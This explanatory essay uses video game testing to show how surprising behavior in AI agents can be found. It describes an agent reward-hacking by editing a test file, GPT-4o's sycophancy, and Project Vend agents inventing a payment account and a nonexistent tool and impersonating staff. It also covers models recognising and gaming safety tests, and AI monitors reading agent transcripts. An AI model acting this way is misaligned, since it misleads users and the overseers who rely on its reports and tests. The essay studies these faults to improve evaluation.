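# What Video Game Testing Suggests About Finding Surprising Behavior in AI Agents

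## What counts as surprising behavior in a game and in an AI agent

In video game testing, people, and increasingly programs, play an unfinished game to find problems. Many of these are ordinary, such as a missing texture or a door that won't open. The harder ones occur when parts that work individually cause problems in combination. *A Survey of Video Game Testing* (Politowski, Petrillo and Guéhéneuc, 2021) cites a definition of such emergent behavior: system behavior that does not appear in any description of the system's components and therefore surprises its designers.

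An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting on something, such as a game, a computer or the web. Agents sometimes reach their goals in ways that nobody planned, in settings too large for anyone to check by hand. Game studios have dealt with this problem for decades, so their methods are worth studying closely.

### How a studio tests a game

Politowski and his colleagues drew on 96 academic papers, along with conference talks and developers' retrospectives, and found that studios rely almost exclusively on people playing the game and on what those people know. *Untangling the Spaghetti Code in Game Development* (2026) reports that Rzig and colleagues found automated tests in only 25 of 97 open-source game and virtual-reality projects, and that those tests covered about 15 percent of the code on average. Researchers at the publisher EA estimated that testing the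 601 features of the shooter *Battlefield V* by hand would take about half a million hours, or some 300 work years.

Game testing starts with a test plan. *Introducing the Quality Assurance Pipeline*, an undated Game Developer post by a practitioner, describes how the head of the quality assurance (QA) team usually assigns each tester particular levels or areas so that the team covers as much of the game as possible. Within each area, testers explore freely and try to break things.

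A tester who finds something wrong must write it up so that a stranger can see it. Sloperama's *How To Write A Game Bug Report* (2013), by Tom Sloper, a teacher of game QA at the University of Southern California, divides the report into a summary, the actual result, the expected result, the steps to replicate the problem, and its severity. *Tracking Down Game Bugs* (Mullich, 2015) gives the example of a gun that should fire eight shots after reloading but fires six, which someone who didn't know the expected number would not notice.

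Mullich also asks for a reproduction rate, the share of attempts on which the bug appears, because a team that cannot reproduce a bug may be unable to fix it. Testers usually make no more than five attempts, so a bug that appears once in fifty attempts will usually seem impossible to reproduce. One team in Politowski and colleagues' sample was vaguely aware of a bug in an arena, struggled to reproduce it, and never properly identified it.

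Bugs are graded by severity on a letter scale. An A bug crashes the game or stops the player from progressing, while a D bug is a minor problem or a suggestion. The lead tester removes duplicates and vague reports, and a manager decides which of the remaining bugs to fix and which to leave. The developers of another game in the same sample shipped it with known faults in edge cases because they were afraid to change the code weeks before submission.

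Testers do not accept a fix until they have repeated the original steps without producing the bug. If the bug comes back, they reopen the report. Because any repair can break something else, they also run regression tests, which check whether features that worked before a change still work. These tests take some judgment, since some changes are deliberate. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of a movement update that may alter a character's jump on purpose. A test that compares every new jump with the old one would report the intended change as a fault.

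All of this is testing for faults. Studios also test for enjoyment, and Racheva (2019), in *Testing practices in indie game development from a software engineering perspective*, explains the difference using a platform game like *Super Mario*. Playtesting shows whether the pace suits the player, the jumps are manageable and the reward at the end is worth the effort, while QA testing shows whether the software calculates the jump correctly every time. The two overlap, since any player will notice a jump that behaves erratically. But the small studio that Racheva interviewed treated bugs found in playtests as a by-product, and paid an outside firm to look for faults shortly before release. One studio is weak evidence about the whole industry. Wilkins (2023), in *Learning to Identify Bugs in Video Games*, uses "playtesting" more broadly, for any testing by play, whether for enjoyment or for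 faults. In the narrower sense, a playtest is a session in which people play an unfinished game while the studio watches or records them.

### Why emergent bugs escape feature-by-feature checks

A test plan divides a game into features, but emergent bugs come from combinations of features. The dungeon game *The Binding of Isaac* had 100 items at launch, and 70 percent of them stack, so a player can carry the effects of many at once. Checking each item alone takes 100 checks, but the same items form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, which could be tried with any of five playable characters. Edmund McMillen, the designer, wrote in the magazine Game Developer (2012) that some bugs took more than 100,000 players four weeks to find. This figure is limited evidence about testing, because McMillen admits he released the game more or less untested, expecting it to flop. Ordinary testing would have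 caught some of the bugs those players found, but it would have been unlikely to catch those caused by the rarest combinations.

Automation does not remove the difficulty, because most automated tests check individual parts of a game. According to a conference talk that Politowski and colleagues summarize, the studio Rare had more than 23,000 automated tests for its game *Sea of Thieves*. About 5 percent loaded a portion of the game and checked an interaction in it, while more than 90 percent were lighter tests of smaller pieces.

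*Software Testing Beyond Closed Worlds* (Kato, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-world games, in which players roam a large map and choose their own goals, cannot be tested exhaustively. What happens at any moment depends on the whole history of play. The same inputs can also produce different results, because the physics and computer-controlled characters vary between runs and a small change in timing can have a large effect. The paper proposes that testers measure how often a bad outcome occurs and under what conditions, instead of giving a single pass or fail verdict. This is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that it finds more bugs. But the paper's description of open-world games also fits AI agents well, since an agent given the same task twice may approach it differently each time.

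### Agents, environments and graders

The environment is the world or task setting an agent acts in, including the rules that determine what its actions do. A chess program's environment is the board and the rules of chess, and a coding agent's is a computer with its files and tools. A grader is the code or model that scores the agent's work, in training or in testing. During training, developers adjust the agent to earn higher scores, so the grader influences how the agent comes to behave.

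Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a calendar program that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The project includes a test that runs the program on 1900 and checks that the answer is "no". The grader runs the tests and gives full marks if they pass. The agent changes the expected answer in the test file to "yes" and stops. Every test now passes, but the program still treats 1900 as a leap year.

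Editing the test is an unintended strategy, a way of reaching a goal or a score that the designers did not foresee or want. It is also reward hacking, because it earns a high score from the grader without doing the intended task. The test file that the agent could overwrite is the exploit, an oversight that a player or agent can use to its advantage. An agent can also surprise its developers harmlessly, for example by replacing the whole leap-year routine with a call to a standard library. Perhaps nobody foresaw that change either, but it is harmless because the calendar still works.

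Game testers seldom have to worry about the first kind of surprise. Wilkins, who writes about software agents that test games, counts the testing software as part of the environment, but describes the agent as being inside the game unless someone specifically allows it to observe or act on that software. In the calendar example, someone has unintentionally given the agent that access.

### The agent as player and the agent as product

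The edited test resembles a game bug in two ways, and it matters a lot which one a tester has in mind.

In one comparison, the environment is the buggy game and the agent is the player who exploits it. A player who finds a gap in a wall and skips half a level has done nothing wrong, because the defect is in the wall. Likewise, the defect here is in the file permissions and in a grader that checks only test results. The developer follows almost the same process as a game studio, recording the steps, making the test file read-only, and running the agent again to confirm that the trick no longer works. The developer wants many players of many kinds to try to break the environment before anyone trains an agent in it.

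In the other comparison, the agent is the product under test, and the players are the evaluators, the people or programs that put it into situations and study what it does. The defect is now the agent's tendency to edit a test when that is easier than repairing the program. Locking one file does not remove that tendency. The same agent might next write a program that gives the right answer for 1900 and the wrong one for 1800. Fixing the defect means retraining the agent or changing its instructions, and no programmer can point to the faulty line. Reproducing it means measuring how often it occurs over many runs.

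Treating the agent as the product leads to two further differences. First, evaluators work from the transcript, the full record of an agent's messages, actions and tool results in one run, and they need all of it. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* gives the reason in its discussion of game repair. A screenshot doesn't show whether an action failed or was never attempted, but a log of the inputs does. Second, a model may recognize that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently from how it would in real use. A game does not ordinarily change its behavior because someone is testing it.

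A developer who fixes a loophole in an environment prevents every agent that later trains there from exploiting it, but learns little about what the current agent would do elsewhere. If the developer instead trains the current agent not to edit tests, the next agent can still edit the test file.

### The oracle problem

In both comparisons, a search finds nothing unless something can recognize a fault. Wilkins divides bug detection into search (playing until a bug occurs) and identification (noticing that it has occurred). Researchers had made much less progress on identification than on search. A program can walk through a wall that should be solid without detecting a bug.

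Software testers call whatever makes this judgment the oracle. It may be a rule, a crash signal, a person or a model. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into an input, a program, an output and an oracle, and also uses leap years to show why the oracle is the difficult part. A function receives 1900 and returns "no". To judge that answer, the oracle needs a source for the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The oracle problem is that, for most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

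Testers can identify a crash as a bug without specifying what the game should have done. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes TITAN, a system for testing large online role-playing games, which records every crash as a bug together with the actions that led up to it. TITAN also flags actions whose duration differs from the recorded average, but someone has to choose how much deviation to tolerate. A narrow tolerance catches subtle bugs that a wide one would miss, but it also raises more false alarms.

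A program can check whether a player is outside the map only after a developer has defined where the map ends. That definition may still be wrong about a particular spot, such as a hidden room that a designer put outside the boundary on purpose. *GBQA* (2026), a benchmark that scores language models as game testers, allows for such cases. Its labelling rules class a report as a non-bug if the behavior is odd but agrees with the design specification, and as uncertain if the specification is too ambiguous about what was intended.

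Some surprising behavior is a clever move that no specification mentions. In the fighting game *Street Fighter II*, special moves failed if the player pressed the button too fast, so the developers made the timing more lenient. As a side effect, players could start a special move after landing an ordinary hit, and so string attacks together. The lead designer, Akira Nishitani, said that the team found this interesting, saw no bugs come of it, and kept it (Rose, 2013, *Street Fighter II designer opens up about the cancelling 'bug'*). It became a staple of fighting games. Nishitani would not call it a bug, since the team adopted it during development. According to Shea (2022), *Returning To Round One*, the producer Noritaka Funamizu stumbled on combinations of attacks while playtesting, and he described the discovery as a glitch. No oracle could have determined whether the move was a bug or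 a feature by watching the screen, because the designers decided it was a feature only after they had seen it.

An AI agent's environment already contains an oracle, the grader, and reward hacking means getting a pass from it without doing the task as intended. In the calendar example, the grader marks the run as a success at the moment the fault occurs. A developer needs a second oracle to catch the fault, such as a rule against changes to test files or a person who reads the transcript.

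A language model could also do the reading, but its verdict would need some backing. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models write oracles for ordinary software or act as them, and in just over half of the studies the oracle reached its verdict without a specification. Such oracles can work on software that nobody has specified, but a developer who disputes a verdict has little to check it against. Mughal and Bilal recommend that the developer ask what could be cited to defend the verdict. Sloperama's advice to human testers raises the same question about a report that pressing X "usually" opens the door, which could mean usually in this game, in other games, or at home.

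## Watching people play unfinished games

Microsoft's user research laboratory has done some of the best-documented work on watching players. Much of it concerned *Halo*, Bungie's series of science-fiction shooters for the Xbox console. Before *Halo 3* went on sale in September 2007, the laboratory logged about 3,000 hours of play from some 600 people, Wired reported that year. The laboratory's equipment included one-way mirrors and button-tracking software, according to Microsoft's page about Randy Pagulayan, who led user research on *Halo* and has a doctorate in experimental psychology.

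Bungie's employees also tested *Halo 3*, playing an early version every afternoon, Burns recalled in the magazine *Kill Screen*. But people who play a game every day soon know it too well to be confused by it, so the laboratory brought in players from outside.

### Who plays and what researchers ask

Three of the laboratory's researchers, Davis, Steury and Pagulayan, described two kinds of session in *A survey method for assessing perceptions of a game* (2005). In a usability test, researchers watch a few people, perhaps eight, and study what they do. The other kind relies on a survey of 25 to 35 people, picked from a database of players, who resemble the game's likely buyers. For a basketball game, they want people who have played other basketball games but not this one.

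The players sit at identical stations with headphones on, unable to see what the others are doing. A moderator tells them to play as they would at home, and the session usually lasts an hour. Afterwards they rate the fun, the pace, the controls and so on, and describe in their own words what they liked and disliked.

Most of the questions stay the same from game to game, because a rating means little by itself. If 70 percent of players like the animation in a basketball game, the designers need to know how similar games scored before spending money to improve it. Repeating the questions also shows whether a change has worked. In the squad shooter *Brute Force*, players spent far longer on the second mission than the designers intended, and found it too long, linear and restricting. The team shortened it and moved later missions forward. A second session confirmed that players found the new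 order more fun.

Davis and colleagues concentrated on the first hour of play because players who dislike a game's opening often quit. That suits a study of enjoyment, but these sessions reveal very little about faults that appear after twenty hours.

### One problem from observation to fix

The researchers' clearest example comes from the first game in the series, *Halo: Combat Evolved*. The designers had built one mission for fighting at short range, but in usability tests, novices started shooting their assault rifles as soon as they saw an enemy in the distance. Players could complete the mission that way.

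This strategy was unintended in the same sense that an AI agent's can be. The game didn't crash and nobody broke its rules, so an automatic check for crashes or rule violations would have found nothing wrong. The researchers noticed the strategy because they were watching and knew how the designers wanted people to play.

The designers then changed the environment. The aiming marker normally turned red over an enemy to show that a shot would hit, and they made it do so only when the player was closer. They also made enemies run for cover when fired at from far away. In follow-up tests, players moved in before fighting. They also reported more satisfaction with their weapons and seemed to enjoy the game more, though Davis and colleagues describe the first of these findings as anecdotal.

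### Linking the log to video and questions

Bungie also had the game record what players did. *Bungie Weekly Update 5/25/07* (Frankie, 2007), a news post by a Bungie employee, included a "heat map" of the level Valhalla, with redder marks where players killed and died more often. Frankie explained that a red patch could be good or bad, because designers want some parts of a level to be dangerous, and a level with an all-blue heat map would be boring. The team therefore compared the heat map with other data before deciding that a level had a problem. The fix might be as simple as giving the defending team a rocket launcher or as hard as rearranging the terrain.

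Snapshots of players' positions at fixed times can reveal other problems. If some players have reached the far end of a level after ten minutes and others are near the start, the route may be unclear, though the snapshot doesn't show what confused them.

Microsoft researchers developed a method called TRUE (Tracking Real-Time User Experience) for studying how people play unfinished games. Schuh, Gunn and colleagues (2008) presented it to game developers in *TRUE Instrumentation*. TRUE combines three records. The game logs each event and its circumstances, such as where a player died and which weapon killed them. Researchers can look up the moment of each event in a video of the session. Players also answer short questions as they play, such as how hard the last fight was.

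Suppose the log contains forty deaths at a bridge where the designers expected five. A researcher sorts the deaths by cause, finds that most were falls, and watches the video of those moments. It shows players backing away from an enemy and stepping off an edge they can't see. If the players say they had no idea why they died, the designers know what to fix, whereas from the log alone they might have made the enemy weaker.

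It is hard to find a good time to ask players about their experience. UXPA Magazine's *Using Biometrics to Reveal Insights into the Player Experience* points out that questions during play interrupt and change the experience, while players who answer afterwards may have forgotten what it was like. Short questions reduce the interruption but don't eliminate it.

In a real example from a later game, a surprising count led developers to watch videos of play. Microsoft released a public test version of *Halo 5: Guardians* in late 2014. According to Microsoft's *The high-tech research behind making Halo 5*, players appeared to be winning a medal every few minutes that was supposed to be rare, awarded for catching a gun in mid-air after a grenade explosion. Gameranx reports that the developers watched the linked videos and saw players throw a grenade at a weapon, wait for the explosion, then walk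 over and pick the weapon up. Windows Central's *Microsoft Research joins 343 Industries on the hunt for Halo 5's bugs* explains that the game treated any weapon inside a grenade's blast radius as eligible. The developers quickly fixed the fault, which they had found only because they expected the medal to be rare.

Researchers can also run think-aloud sessions, in which players describe what they are doing as they play and nobody prompts or corrects them. *Valve's Approach to Playtesting* (Ambinder, 2009) recommends this method for learning why players act as they do and for finding details that observers missed. Ambinder, an experimental psychologist at the game company Valve, also warns that talking distracts players and makes the session artificial. Players' explanations can also be wrong, because people often don't know why they do what they do. Even silent observers can affect how people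 play, which is similar to evaluation awareness in AI models.

In an early usability test of *Brute Force*, watching players closely helped explain why they kept dying. The crosshairs widened while the player moved, to signal that shots would be less accurate, and a circle closed around the crosshairs as the weapon locked on to a target. Players did not notice the widening, could not understand why they missed while running, and believed they had locked on when they had not. No participant managed to use the lock. The designers removed it and made the crosshairs mostly static, and in later tests people could aim and shoot effectively. If the designers had relied on a map of deaths, they might have weakened the enemies instead.

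Players' opinions of a design they haven't tried are less reliable. Pixel Poppers' *The time I tried to ruin Halo 2* summarizes former Microsoft researcher John Hopson's account of a misleading study. Players expected to dislike a design choice, but their expectation did not establish that they would dislike it once they played.

### Hunting for faults on purpose

Ambinder writes in his slides that Valve's playtests are "not bug testing". Studios leave most bug testing to professional testers, who deliberately play in ways ordinary players seldom do.

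At the edges of maps, testers walk along walls, jump into corners and climb on scenery, looking for gaps in the level that a player could fall through. They also do things in an odd order, such as picking up a key before meeting the character who asks for it, or leaving a fight halfway through and coming back after finishing the quest. Some combine actions and events that designers probably considered separately, such as entering a vehicle just as it explodes.

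*Computer Games Are Serious Business and so is their Quality* (2018), based on a survey and a case study of practitioners, advises testers to expect faults in a game's physics and rules, especially where players can perform the same action in several ways. If a player can get through a door with a key, with explosives or by following another character, a programmer may have added a check to one method and forgotten the other two.

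Testers also act as the oracle, deciding whether what they find is a bug. According to *Learning to Identify Perceptual Bugs in 3D Video Games* (2022), they draw on their experience of games and the real world, as well as their knowledge of the intended behavior. This lets them notice when a character's dialogue contradicts an earlier scene, a kind of bug that would be difficult to write a rule for.

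A studio can also reduce the number of combinations its testers have to check. When a player asked why *Halo 3* offered only preset controller layouts, Frankie replied that the team had to test each combination, and mentioned the button glitches in *Halo 2*.

### What a public test adds

In a public beta, a studio releases part of an unfinished game to anyone who qualifies. The *Halo 3* beta ran for about four weeks in May and June 2007. In *Beta convinces Microsoft that Halo 3 will light a fire under Xbox*, Fortt (2007) reports that 820,000 people played for a total of more than 12 million hours, an average of over 14 hours each.

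Brian Jarrard, who managed Bungie's relations with players, told GamesRadar+ that the studio's main goal was to gather real-world networking data at a large scale. Bungie soon found that it had too few servers, and had greatly expanded them by the second day. A few dozen players in a laboratory could not have put that load on them. *Bungie Weekly Update* (Frankie, 2007) also lists "general bug-bashing" among the benefits.

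Players found a hidden menu of custom games, with vehicles and weapons that Bungie had not meant to include in the beta. GamesRadar+ (2007) published a recipe for unlocking it. At least six people gathered in a lobby. A friend outside the group created a match and invited the group's leader, who accepted and brought everyone along. The game then threw one person out, and that person could open the menu. Professional testers look for odd sequences like this, and the recipe gave Bungie's programmers steps to follow. Some players had reached the menu through a network error instead, and GamesRadar+ wished its readers luck in replicating that. Those players had shown only that another route existed.

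Davis and colleagues consider beta tests crucial for finding bugs but much weaker for judging how a game plays. Volunteers tend to be experts, they play at home, where the studio controls almost nothing, and they choose what to report and how. Bungie gave more weight to its automatic records than to individual complaints. Frankie joked that his own claims about how he died were a poor basis for removing weapons. Bungie did still look for patterns in what players said.

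Smaller studios may test in public for much longer by selling an unfinished game and improving it with players' help. *An empirical study of early access games on the Steam platform* (Lin, Bezemer and Hassan, 2018) found that 15 percent of games on Steam, an online store for PC games, had used this model. Developers described 88 percent of those games as independent productions.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

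The difference between the laboratory and the beta matters most for rare faults. Let *p* be the chance that a fault occurs in one hour of play. If the hours are independent, the chance that *n* hours pass without the fault is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The expected number of occurrences is *n* × *p*.

If a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, so that *p* is 0.00001, the laboratory's 3,000 hours give about a 3 percent chance of seeing it. The table adds a team of thirty professional testers and assumes that each plays for 2,000 hours a year. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues, 2022) cites thirty testers for one commercial game.

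| Who plays | Hours | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Halo 3* laboratory players | 3,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Thirty testers for a year | 60,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| *Halo 3* public beta | 12 million | 120 | Almost 100% |

A 95 percent chance of seeing the fault once would take about 300,000 hours, or five years of work for the thirty testers.

The same formula, with each person counted as one trial, shows why eight people can be enough to reveal confusion. If a quarter of all players would misread an aiming marker, a session of eight has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one player in a hundred would, the chance falls to 8 percent. A small test that finds no problems is therefore fairly good evidence against common ones, but it does almost nothing to rule out rare ones.

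However, some hours of play are more likely to reveal a fault than others. Professional testers improve their chances by raising *p*. If a tester's deliberate attempts made the fault a hundred times more frequent, 3,000 hours would give a 95 percent chance of finding it. But *p* is zero for anything players cannot reach. The *Halo 3* beta offered only three maps, so its 12 million hours of play could not reveal a fault confined to the single-player campaign.

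A fault can also occur without the developers discovering it. Of the 120 players who run into the fault, some will blame their internet connection and others will carry on playing. A few may complain without being able to say what they did just before it happened. Software can send crash reports without the player's help, which avoids some of these problems, but only for faults that cause a crash.

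### Urgent updates and bugs that studios already know about

Games still go on sale with serious faults despite all this testing. Politowski and colleagues note that game projects are notorious for bugs at release, whatever their budget or team size. Lin, Bezemer and Hassan (2017), in *Studying the Urgent Updates of Popular Games on the Steam Platform*, examined 50 popular games for urgent updates, which developers release when a problem cannot wait for the next scheduled update. Tufano and colleagues report that the study found urgent updates in 80 percent of the games, and cite this as a sign of how hard games are to test.

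The figure is good evidence that serious problems regularly reach players, but weaker evidence about what testers missed, because it counts games rather than faults. A studio may have known about a fault before release and misjudged how much it would matter, or introduced it in a later update.

Studios also release games with bugs they know about but have chosen not to fix. One reason is timing. When Frankie wrote about the heat map in May 2007, four months before *Halo 3* went on sale, it was already too late to rearrange a level's terrain. Two weeks later he estimated that the team had a month or two of core work left, since manufacturing and shipping the discs would take several weeks. Another reason is that a late fix might break something else.

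*Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* (2023) surveyed developers, testers and players about different kinds of bug. The priority of fixing a bug correlated moderately with its severity and only weakly with its frequency. A studio with limited time may therefore fix a rare crash before a minor flaw that nearly every player sees.

Other bugs are partly outside the studio's control. One *Halo 3* beta player, whose console was connected by VGA cable, reported a line of random colors along the top of every menu. Frankie confirmed the bug and said the team was working on it. He added that such bugs were well known and that some displays would always need manual adjustment to accept the signal.

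## Watching AI models in use before release

AI developers also let people try a model before releasing it. The best-documented failure of such a trial involved an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. Its staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was flattering users. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and later, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

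This behavior is usually called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge its answers, making the answers look better without improving them. This is very close to reward hacking, with people in place of the grader.

The fault resembles an emergent bug. OpenAI tests many small changes to a model separately and then combines them into one update. Each of the main changes in this update had looked beneficial by itself. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and neither post describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time to confirm it.

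### What OpenAI's checks showed

The automated tests, which covered personality and skills such as math and coding, generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. The comparison relied on aggregate data, such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use.

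The only warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model and know the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Some said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague concerns against good numbers and launched the update because the trial users had liked it, a decision it now says was wrong.

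A game level is meant to be enjoyed, so when players say they enjoyed it, that is good evidence that it works. Users' approval of a chatbot is weaker evidence, because people may enjoy flattery that does them no good. In its first post, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The A/B test also had no observer like the researchers who noticed novices shooting from too far away in *Halo*. The people at OpenAI who knew how the model should behave took part in a separate check, and OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the A/B test's totals.

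OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The sycophancy tests should catch this fault if it returns. The volunteers may not help much with a similar fault, since they could enjoy flattery as much as the users in the A/B test did.

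### An office shop run by an AI agent

Some faults appear only when an agent works for a long time. *Project Vend* describes a trial in early 2025 in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model had already been released, but the trial was much like a playtest because customers did whatever they liked while the developers watched.

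The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices, searched the web, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shop for an hourly fee and also posed as the wholesalers without telling the agent.

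Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and free items. When one employee questioned the point of a 25 percent staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A scripted test could easily have found that Claudius gave in to requests for discounts by having a simulated customer ask repeatedly. Finding that it would resume discounts after saying it would stop would have taken a longer simulation, like Andon Labs' existing Vending-Bench, in which models run an imaginary vending business.

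Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. A one-line rule comparing the account with the real one would have caught this, but someone would have had to think of the rule beforehand.

The strangest episode began on March 31, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah," a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. After a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff many times. It then recorded in its notes an imaginary meeting at which security explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and it went back to normal.

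It is hard to think of a script that would have produced this. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered, so there are no known steps for reproducing it.

### Better tools and more inventive customers

In December, Anthropic published a second account under the same title, *Project Vend* (2025). It had switched to newer models, given Claudius better tools and added a second agent as its chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before replying to a request.

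The chief executive was less useful. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunds and credits gave up all of the revenue from a sale instead of part of it. A scripted test that counted only discounts would have shown a large improvement.

Some mornings, staff found that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that it had discussed a similar pattern in its system card for Claude 4, the document that describes how it tested the model and what it found. Evaluators can look for this behavior by leaving two agents to talk to each other unsupervised.

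Finding other faults took inventive people. A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. The fault came to light because one person made an odd request and another happened to know the law. The author of a scripted test would have had to think of both.

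During a vote on what to call the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name, then suggested that the name include a colleague's. Claudius announced that the colleague had become the actual chief executive. A test author might well have tried a false claim about votes, but would have been less likely to expect that result.

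By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than 500 users. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) includes a case that shows the value of follow-up questions. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled a shopping cart on Amazon. When a doubtful employee kept asking about it, the agent gave the tool's name, its inputs and where it ran. No such tool existed. A tester with a fixed list of questions might have accepted the first answer.

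In another case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only users' names, so it could not detect the copy. The developers could fix this fault in the software around the agent much as a studio fixes a gap in a game's wall, but they cannot fix an agent's eagerness to please that way. During a "happy hour", one agent sold a customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and it agreed to sell another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

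Neither company reports what scripted tests of the same agents found over the same period, so the comparisons here are a matter of judgment. The accounts are also collections of striking incidents, and show that these behaviors can happen but not how often.

### A store and a café in 2026

After its work in an office, Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco in April 2026 called Andon Market, run by an agent named Luna. According to SFist (2026), the company signed a three-year lease and told the agent to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the store ready but scheduled no staff for opening day, a mistake a checklist would have caught.

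Luna, the AI agent running a San Francisco store, handles hiring, pricing and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). In August the store dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Humans reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried out the dismissal (Pandey, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. A short test could hardly have shown this, because an agent needs time to write a policy and then lose track of it.

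A second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that it advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. According to an Andon Labs account quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Mona then ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested using a high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

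A real setting can expose mistakes like these that a simulation might miss. Someone designing a simulated café may not think to specify whether it has a stove, and then the simulation cannot reveal that the agent failed to check. Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A scripted test could check for impersonation, but its designer would have to foresee why the agent might try it.

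### Fresh eyes and too much to read

Newcomers help in these trials for the same reason they help a game studio. Anthropic's employees attacked Claudius for months, then lost interest as an AI-run shop in the office came to seem normal. So Anthropic gave reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* control of a machine in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire inventory.

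Watching everything an agent does is much harder than watching a player. A researcher can watch an hour of play in an hour. An agent that writes 50 words a second produces 180,000 words in an hour, which would take a person 12 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

With seven machines, Andon Labs could still read almost every exchange with a customer, but not all of the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to each other, so it had AI models read the rest. Some models read short, overlapping stretches of the transcripts while the agents work, and report obvious misbehavior. They often cannot determine whether an agent's statement is true, because the evidence may be outside the stretch they are reading. Andon Labs therefore periodically has a reasoning model check much longer stretches for misbehavior.

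Its report does not estimate how much these reviewing models miss, a question that applies to any automated auditor. People could get a rough idea by reading a random sample of the transcripts in which the models found nothing wrong. Without such a check, the staff who know how the agent should behave mainly see what the models select, and may never see a fault that nobody told the models to look for.

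### Models that recognize a test

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports how often the model showed evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognized it was probably being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the method. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit with tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, so readers cannot tell whether the audit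 made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 with a different measure. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports the results from that model's system card. Opus 4.6 recognized a test in 80 percent of cases, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but it mentioned this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. An evaluator who only searched transcripts for remarks about being tested would therefore badly underestimate how often the model can recognize a test.

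*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

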